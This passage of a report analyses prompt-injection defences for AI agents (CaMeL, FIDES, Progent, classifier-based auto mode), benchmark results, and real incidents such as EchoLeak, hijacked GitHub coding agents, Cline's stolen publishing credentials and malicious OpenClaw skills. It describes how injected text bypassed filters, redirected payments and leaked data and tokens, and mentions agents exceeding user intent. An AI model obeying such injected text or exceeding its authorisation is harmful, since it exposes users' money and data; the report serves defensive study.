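An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve its actions. Property C is broader than the last part of the trifecta because it covers payments and deletions as well as leaks.

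Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive. Without C, it can write to trusted recipients, but a person must check any other message before it goes out. An agent can also switch properties partway through a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

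Under the rule, an attacker who takes full control of the model through hostile text still can't use it both to reach private data and to send that data out. Meta gives no figure for the tasks lost, but Priya's agent could run only with approval, because it reads strangers' invoices, has access to her bank account and sends money. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some sought-after uses, such as background work in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

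### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) proposes a different approach, CaMeL, which lets an agent keep all three properties but divides the work between two models. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a "privileged" model writes a program using only the user's request, and a "quarantined" model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL checks every tool call against security policies about where each argument came from.

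Suppose Priya asks her agent to pay this week's invoices from her regular suppliers. With CaMeL, the work might go like this:

1. The planning model receives her request and a list of tools. Before anything opens an email, it writes a program that will fetch the invoices, extract the supplier, order number and amount from each, look up the supplier's bank account in Priya's records, and pay if the amount matches an order.
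2. The reading model receives each invoice and returns the supplier, order number and amount.
3. The program finds the order and the account. CaMeL checks where the payment details came from, and the bank's tool makes the payment.

An attacker might hide a line in an invoice asking for copies of Priya's contracts. Even if the line completely fooled the reading model, no contracts would be sent, because that model has no email tool and the program has no step that sends them. An invoice with a new bank account number would not redirect the payment either, because the program takes the number from Priya's records. If the planning model had written a program that took the number from the invoice, a policy could still block the payment, because CaMeL would have traced the number to an outsider's email. A false invoice that matched a real order would be paid, as it might be by a human clerk.

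CaMeL is the closest thing agents have to the fix for SQL injection, because it settles the program before any outside text arrives. David C's argument still holds for the model that reads that text, which can be confused as easily as before. But when a task's steps follow from the user's request, CaMeL prevents most of the resulting harm. The comparison with SQL injection fails when the agent must read something to learn what to do next. If a supplier writes that its invoices are now on a web portal, Priya's program has no step for visiting the portal, so the supplier goes unpaid.

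CaMeL also depends on someone writing suitable policies for each set of tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which inherits features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

Ma and colleagues measured how much defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates work such as banking, messaging and travel booking. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion the most. Two filters in the same test reduced task completion by between a quarter and a half, so CaMeL reduced it by at least about a quarter on those four models.

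### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's checks on the origin of data are a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program uses it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a Microsoft system called FIDES around such labels. One label records whether data is trusted, and another can record who may read it. When an agent combines items *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter label:

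- the result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers of the result = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, then only Bob may read a summary of both. A policy can then forbid the agent from sending money if the model had read anything untrusted before deciding to, or from sending data to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

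Such policies severely limit an agent when applied simply, because one email from outside makes the whole conversation untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced them on a basic agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in the workplace chat program Slack. The share of travel tasks it completed barely changed.

FIDES recovers some of this loss by storing untrusted results in named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the plan depends on what a variable contains, an isolated model reads the contents and returns an answer in a restricted form. For example, the isolated model can check whether any of three emails asks for a meeting and return only yes or no to the planner. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details and the planner passes them, still unread,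 to the calendar tool. An attacker could cause a bogus calendar entry, but could influence the planner only through the yes or no, which is one bit. If the answer instead selected one of eight actions, it would carry three bits. The attacker could then steer the agent to any of the eight, so the user would have to be able to tolerate all of them.

FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when its policies were enforced, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without those policies. FIDES also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Models that plan better may therefore reduce the drawbacks of this design.

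The test favoured FIDES because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real company has no list of the fields that attackers will use. The guarantee also covers the agent's actions but not the text it produces, so a hostile email could still make the isolated model return an empty summary.

### Granting only the permissions a task needs

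Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), applies it to individual tool calls. It keeps a list of rules, such as one allowing payments only to certain accounts. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

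Under Progent, Priya's agent might start with permission to read this week's mail, look up suppliers and pay the accounts in her records. When the agent reaches a particular invoice, the policy could narrow to allow payment only to that supplier's account. A hostile invoice might fool both the agent and the model that writes the policy into trying to add a new payee. The solver would classify that change as an expansion of the agent's permissions, and the payment would wait for Priya's approval.

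A real supplier's new portal would also require an expansion. If Priya approved it, Progent could finish the job where CaMeL could not. But a criminal's fake portal would produce much the same request, so her safety would depend on her telling the two requests apart.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while roughly maintaining the share of tasks completed. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies and is weak evidence for the guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, though that share would probably be higher in work that changes direction more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that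 people make errors when they write such policies by hand, and that having a model update them introduces another possible weakness.

### Do people read what they approve?

Both the Rule of Two and Progent eventually rely on a person's judgment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how often users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, during which the research firm running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

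The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

Reviewers this inattentive would help the company in the earlier example only a little. If they stop 13.6% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the company's ceiling at a 2% attack success rate rises from $2 million to about $2.3 million.

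Frequent requests also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Asking less often may help, because users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data or money would go. Priya might do better reviewing one weekly list of payments, with new payees at the top, than forty separate requests.

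### Classifiers in place of a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with two automated checks. A probe scans whatever a tool returns and, if the content looks like an injection, adds a warning before the agent reads it. Before any potentially harmful action runs, a classifier built on a second language model judges whether the user authorised it.

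The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that its tools returned. An attacker's web page therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations can't influence it. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must ask a person.

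This design rarely keeps the agent from completing its work. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, and after a block the agent can usually find another way to proceed. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

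Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. Adding the testers' own refusals would have stopped only six more of the 1,053. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode or other safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance mostly explains why none of the 720 succeeded. Anthropic's probes did much worse against the stronger version of Shade.

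Classifiers offer no guarantee. OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must never happen automatically, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode would also have a particular weakness with invoices. Its classifier never receives what the agent read, so it can't distinguish an account number taken from Priya's records from one in a stranger's email. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

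### Adaptive attacks and changing tasks

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against an attacker who learns. The attacker can plant text where an agent will read it, but sees only whether the attack worked. A language model uses those results to rewrite the attack, six times by default.

Filters that search for suspicious text did badly. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed the crude attack, but the rewritten one was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number on it. PIGuard let it through because no sentence in it read as a command, and the agent paid it. This supports David C's warning against trying to block known bad phrases.

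Designs that restrict actions resisted attacks much better. Attacks on Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, a defence that Ma and some of the same colleagues designed, blocks a call when a sensitive detail, such as a payee, comes from untrusted content instead of the user. It also resisted most attacks. Neither design reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by more than seven percentage points.

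The attacks succeeded more often when users left more to the agent. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, standard attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything. The figure was 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when outside content determined the action itself, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. The 87.5% is a rough figure because AgentDojo has only four tasks of that last kind. However, two of the three groups of tasks in a second benchmark showed a similar pattern.

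In the paper introducing that second benchmark, *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence could score well by refusing to deviate from the original plan. Their 60 tasks all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the success rate of a standard, fixed attack.

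| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as data) | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks any changes) | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

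CaMeL completed no tasks, because it fixes its program before the agent learns what the task involves. Progent's errors accumulated over long tasks until its policy blocked almost every useful tool. The lead author, Hao Li, also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT, so researchers favouring their own designs is unlikely to explain the poor results.

CaMeL may still be useful to a company despite its zero on AgentDyn. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning, and a business that handles standard forms may have few such tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the agents couldn't get the help a person could give in practice. But AgentDyn's tasks are much closer than handling standard forms to the work people hope to delegate to autonomous agents.

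In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on a separate benchmark and similarly found that none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some defences that restricted actions used up to three times the computing resources of an unprotected agent, and others refused complex tasks early on.

ROPE, which leaves the agent free to change its plan and checks only the source of sensitive details, is a partial exception. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's tasks, ROPE was the only defence that resisted the standard attack without substantially reducing the number of tasks completed. The result is encouraging for designs of this kind, although the researchers were testing their own system.

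### Work that remains hard to protect

Provenance checks such as ROPE's work less well when a sensitive detail has to come from a stranger. For example, when Priya receives her first invoice from a new supplier, her records contain no account number to check it against. She can telephone the supplier or enter the account herself, as careful businesses already do. The agent then saves her less time, but only on the first payment.

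Restricting an agent's actions gives little protection when the harm lies in the text it produces. In David C's recruitment example, the hidden line in a CV can succeed without a tool call, because the candidate only wants a favourable score. The same is true of attacks on agents that summarise complaints or compare bids. The guarantees of FIDES and Progent do not cover such attacks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also hard to restrict. Progent's rules apply to named tools and their arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. A click on the screen has no such argument, and Shi and colleagues say their method does not yet cover graphical interfaces. A company can avoid the problem by connecting the agent directly to its bank's software, but many websites offer no such connection.

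The hardest case is an agent that handles open-ended correspondence, such as one that reads customers' emails, opens their records and replies on its own. The customer's message legitimately determines what the agent should do, so the agent can't plan all its actions before reading it. The Rule of Two would require a person to approve the replies, and a busy support desk would soon produce long runs of approval requests like those that Anthropic's testers stopped reading. A company could instead limit the agent to a short list of actions, such as resending a receipt to the address on file or refunding up to $50 to the original card, and send everything else to an employee.

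## How much damage has injection done outside the laboratory?

Restricting an agent means that it finishes fewer tasks and uses more computing time and staff attention, so it is worthwhile only if real attackers would otherwise do serious harm. Researchers have hijacked many widely used products and attackers have hijacked a few, but the losses that anyone has publicly traced to prompt injection so far are small. A company's own AI tool has played a part in only one enormous theft, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and that theft may not have involved injection.

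### Flaws that researchers reported

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending an employee one email. If Copilot drew on that email while answering a later question, instructions in the email could make it gather confidential material and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and the safeguard that removed suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact.

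Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much it would expose, but not how likely anyone is to attempt it. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers before the researchers published, and it reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Customers had no known losses and nothing to install, so they had little reason to give up the product.

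Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Microsoft took until July to fix the flaw, and within a year Aim Security had found EchoLeak, which needed no click. Like most of the fixes on Willison's list, each repair blocked only one particular way of sending the data out.

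Coding agents have had similar problems. On GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, some projects run an agent automatically whenever someone proposes a change or reports a bug. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that outsiders could hijack such agents through text in proposals and comments. The affected products were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

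Those agents could reach keys and access tokens, which programs use as passwords for other services, and the researchers made the agents reveal them. No loss is known, and OffSeq's threat bulletin, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, rated the impact as medium and reported no known real attacks. Claw Times, a minor news site citing The Register, reported that all three vendors paid the researchers bounties but none published a security advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies rely on CVEs to learn which of their software needs attention, so a customer who missed the news coverage might never have considered whether to stop using the agent.

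The number of such disclosures depends partly on how hard researchers look. Vendors pay for reports of flaws, and finding one in a famous product brings publicity, so a longer list each year may reflect growing interest more than growing danger. But unlike a benchmark, these disclosures show that injection works on products in everyday use, with their real filters switched on.

### Attacks on real users

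A stolen credential can do a lot of damage if it lets the thief release software to other people. Cline, a popular coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort fault reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put an injection in a report and, through that agent, obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. In February 2026, about a week after Khan made this public, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. Khan concluded that the attacker had found and copied his test of the attack.

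The altered version merely installed another program, the open-source agent OpenClaw, without users' permission. The financial loss was probably slight, but only because the attacker chose that program; the same access could have put password-stealing software on thousands of developers' machines. The case also shows that an attacker may need little skill once a researcher has worked out the method.

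Attackers have also targeted OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, files and messaging apps. A single agent may therefore have access to everything its owner does. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which consist largely of written instructions for the agent. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious. Most belonged to one campaign to spread software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

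Only some of these attacks count as prompt injection. Many of the malicious skills included instructions for the user to install a supposedly necessary program, which is an old kind of fraud. When the agent itself followed the instructions, the attack came closer to injection, although the user had chosen to install the skill. It is unclear how many people installed these skills or how much they lost. OpenClaw's developers responded by scanning skills for malware. Some employers banned the agent, but it kept gaining users.

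### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence that Binance published five days later:

- In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
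- In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

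The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, which North Korea denies.

Press accounts of Binance's findings say that the attackers "used" the AI tool, and none describes an injection. The attackers had no obvious need for one, since they already controlled an engineer's computer and could probably give the tool instructions as that engineer. They may still have used injection, for example by planting text for the tool to read while it worked for the other two developers. But misuse of a real employee's access is the simpler explanation. If it is correct, even a model that resisted every injection would have followed the attackers' instructions.

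It is just as unclear how much of the loss depended on the tool. All $6.3 billion was lost after the attackers used it, but they had been inside Binance's systems on and off for months and might have reached the two developers another way. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, who considers the AI tool the only new element. Segal said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which relied on the tampered software, the fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy code.

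Binance called the theft a "sophisticated, multi-stage campaign", according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. Stopping any one of several stages might have prevented the loss, so it would make no more sense to blame the whole loss on the AI tool than on the job interview. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, attributed it to a compromised laptop that let an attacker submit unauthorised withdrawals, and did not mention AI.

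By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to International Business Times UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). They were pulling money out of an exchange, though, so the withdrawals are not evidence of their attitude to AI agents.

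Binance's own choice is more informative, because it kept the AI tool that the thieves had used, even after what may be the largest theft in history. It rebuilt the tool and the wallet system within a week, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). It may have cut back the tool's permissions, which would reduce the depth of adoption in a way outsiders can't observe. Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reports that Binance has since hired three security companies to review its procedures. Their reviews could settle how the attackers used the tool, if Binance publishes that part.

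The theft gives other companies a reason to limit what an agent can reach, because narrow permissions help against stolen logins as well as injections. It does not imply a higher attack success rate.

### What the published counts measure

None of the four figures often used to measure the damage actually measures it. One comes from Google, which searched archived copies of public web pages for hidden or planted instructions to AI systems and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase shows that more people are trying, or that the same people are planting more text, but not that any agent obeyed. A percentage rise also leaves out the starting level, and Google found few sophisticated attacks among the pages. In the deployment rule, the finding bears on *h*, the hostile share of what an agent reads. Google's search would not cover emails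 or private documents, where an attacker with a particular victim in mind would put the text.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which the security specialist Bruce Schneier co-wrote, deals with how elaborate attacks have become. It defines promptware as text, images or audio that make a language model behave like malicious software. It divides an attack into seven stages:

1. getting the injection in front of the model
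2. overcoming the model's own restrictions
3. finding out what the agent can reach
4. persisting, for instance in the agent's memory
5. receiving further commands from the attacker
6. spreading to other systems or users
7. doing the intended harm

The paper analysed 36 studies and real-world incidents and found at least 21 attacks that had four or more of these stages. This supports its argument that injection is now often only the first step of an attack, as a phishing email is for ordinary malware. But many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and a six-stage demonstration with no victims is counted while a simple theft with fewer than four stages is not. The paper presents the stages as an aid to thinking and says that attackers may skip or merge them, so two analysts could count the stages of the same attack differently.

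In a 2026 survey, four in five firms reported an AI security incident or vulnerability. Firms could answer yes whether their own tester had found a chatbot flaw that was quickly fixed or they had lost their customer records. An incident can also be an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot, or an agent doing harm with no attacker involved. The survey therefore can't show how often injection succeeded, but it suggests that most firms have had some reason to worry, which could affect how much access they give agents.

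The cost figure people usually quote comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which put the average breach at $4.44 million in its 2025 edition. That average covers breaches of all kinds, most of which began with familiar causes such as phishing or stolen passwords. It is a rough guide to *L*, the loss from one successful attack, when an agent has access to customer records, and it is close to the $5 million assumed in the earlier example. But it includes only events serious enough to study, so it would greatly overstate the cost of an incident like Cline's, and multiplying it by the number of firms that reported an "incident or vulnerability" would give an enormous and meaningless total.

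### Why recorded losses may be low

Losses from injection could be low because few attackers try it, or because most agents can't yet reach much worth stealing. In either case, losses could climb steeply once conditions change. Losses could also be higher than they appear, because victims fail to notice attacks or keep quiet about them. If so, companies that rely on public information are already granting agents too much access.

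Injection attacks are difficult to detect. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email that made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail account and pass on what it found. The attack worked every time in their tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the data left from the AI provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's security logs might contain no sign of the theft. Even when a company keeps records of its agent's actions, a hijacked agent's activity can resemble ordinary work because it uses its normal tools and a valid login.

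A company could test for unnoticed theft by planting false records, such as a fictitious customer with a working email address, where only its agent would normally find them. A message to that address would reveal a leak. Providers could also run newer detectors over old logs. If these methods kept finding thefts that nobody had noticed, poor detection would be a large part of the explanation. However, theft of money is less likely to go undetected than theft of data, because companies usually notice when a payment goes to the wrong account, even if they don't know why the agent sent it.

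Victims and vendors also have reasons to stay silent. The three vendors in Guan's case reportedly paid for the findings without issuing advisories. According to Segal, an employee who ran a fake recruiter's file on a work laptop can't report it without admitting to a job search. An employee who connected an unapproved agent to company email would have a similar reason to keep quiet. Many countries require companies to report the loss of personal data, but a public notice may not explain how the attacker got in.

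Comparing the public record with the confidential records of insurers, regulators and the specialist firms that investigate breaches for victims would show whether injection losses are being kept secret. If those groups had handled hundreds of losses while the press had reported a handful, non-disclosure would be the main explanation for the low public count. If they had also seen very few, the cause would have to be poor detection, scarce attackers or agents' narrow access.

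Attackers may be scarce because they have easier methods. The Binance thieves got in by deceiving people, which still works well. Injection is also a gamble because a criminal usually can't tell from outside whether a target has an agent, let alone what the agent can do. Researchers could measure attackers' interest directly by running decoy agents that appear to have access to valuable data and counting the attempts against them. If well-advertised decoys attracted hardly any attacks, low losses would reflect a lack of interest.

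But attackers' interest depends on how much access companies grant to agents, because wider access can make an unprofitable attack lucrative even if the attacker becomes no more skilled. Suppose a criminal spends $50,000 developing an injection and sends it to 100,000 business inboxes. Agents with access to something worth stealing read 1% of the messages, and 0.4% of those attempts succeed. That success rate was Opus 5's for a single attempt in September's benchmark, and the other figures are invented. If each success is worth $5,000, the attack succeeds four times, brings in $20,000 and loses money. If such agents read 20% of the messages, the same attack succeeds 80 times and brings in $400,000.

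Narrow access is therefore a plausible reason for both the small losses and the shortage of attackers. It also makes the record of damage hard to use as evidence about the binding constraint. A company that keeps its agent away from customer records for fear of injection will not lose those records to injection. Losses would be low if the threat were minor, but also if it were serious enough that companies had restricted their agents to avoid it.

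Comparing losses at companies that grant agents full access with losses at similar companies that don't would separate those two possibilities. The comparison would have to count agents as well as thefts, since ten thefts among a hundred agents with full access would be far more alarming than ten among a million. If the companies granting full access had run their agents for a year or more, with good monitoring, and had lost very little, fear of injection would look exaggerated. If they had lost much more than the others, the small total so far would mostly reflect the other companies' caution.

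Existing cases give some reason to expect losses to grow as agents get more access. The Binance thieves spent five months on one target because it held billions of dollars. Small losses at companies whose agents controlled almost nothing are therefore weak evidence that losses would stay small at a company whose agent controls large sums.

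## How widely are agents deployed, and what do organisations say holds them back?

Narrow access can explain the small losses from injection only if companies actually limit their agents' access. Most seem to limit at least what an agent can do without a person involved. Large companies have adopted agents quickly since 2025, but a typical agent still stops after a few steps to wait for a person. It is much harder to tell whether fear of injection is the reason, because almost no surveys include a question specifically about injection.

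### How many companies run agents

The most representative figures cover AI of every kind, not just agents. The US Census Bureau surveys American employers every two weeks, and 24.6% reported using AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the six latest surveys and puts AI use at 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 34% in the smaller size groups.

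The bureau's question mentions "virtual agents" only as one example of AI, so a shopkeeper who asked a chatbot to write an advertisement would also answer yes. This makes the 24.6% a rough upper limit on the share of businesses that run agents. Most businesses that use AI also use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer version of the survey and found that 57% of those using AI had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

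Payment records give a higher figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses on Ramp, a spending-management platform, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. A subscription also doesn't show that anyone uses the product, let alone that it runs as an agent.

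McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people around the world in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, meaning that it had gone beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

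Other surveys disagree, partly because "deployed" has no fixed meaning. The consulting firm KPMG surveys American business leaders every quarter. In September 2025, its *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that 42% of organisations had deployed at least some agents, but the next quarter its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* reported 26%. It is unlikely that more than a third of those companies withdrew their agents within three months, so the respondents or their understanding of the question probably changed. By September 2026 KPMG reported 62%, which it calls deployment in one place and "building, testing, or deploying" in another.

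Companies that are only testing agents can make up most of those counted as adopters. NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents, reported in its survey *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) that 10% of respondents had agents fully in production, 4% were scaling them across departments, 40% were running pilots, and 46% had not started.

McKinsey's 40% is probably the best available estimate for large companies, though its respondents are not a random sample either. If it is roughly right, many large companies already run agents, and fear of prompt injection has not stopped them from starting, but it may still limit what they let those agents do.

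### What agents may reach and do

The closest look at agents in use is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot with users. Agents generally had more depth in their access to data than in their freedom to act. Of the 29 teams that answered a question about data, 69% had an agent that retrieved confidential or sensitive information. But 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

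Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agent by fixing its sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting it plan its own work. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything, and three ran theirs in a test environment separate from live systems. One gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

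According to Pan and colleagues, these teams cared more about correctness than security, and got much of their security from restrictions like these. This makes it hard to tell from the restrictions how much the teams worry about injection, because a read-only agent can't make a damaging change whether it has misunderstood its task or an attacker has taken it over. A team that restricts its agent because of mistakes may not have to decide how much it fears injection until the agent is reliable enough to be worth giving more freedom.

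The sample is small and a year old, and most participants came through the researchers' conferences and professional networks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more recent and uses much more data. It analysed almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's service, along with sessions of Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude classified each call from its text, so it could have missed checks that happened elsewhere.

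Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is a share of actions rather than agents. If an agent opened 124 files and then emailed a customer, 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible, but an attacker might need only the email.

In early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works alone between a user's request and its next stop, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so the share of work that nobody approves step by step is probably higher now.

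Experienced users kept paying attention, interrupting Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed missing context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%). Suspicion of an attack was not among the top five reasons. This suggests that users mostly watch for ordinary problems, although they also can't interrupt a hijacking they don't notice.

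Anthropic noticed that the longest turns had lengthened steadily, without a jump when a new model came out, and concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, users may have held back because they feared attackers, but they could just as well have done so out of habit or because they were still learning which jobs an agent does well.

### Coding agents and the rest

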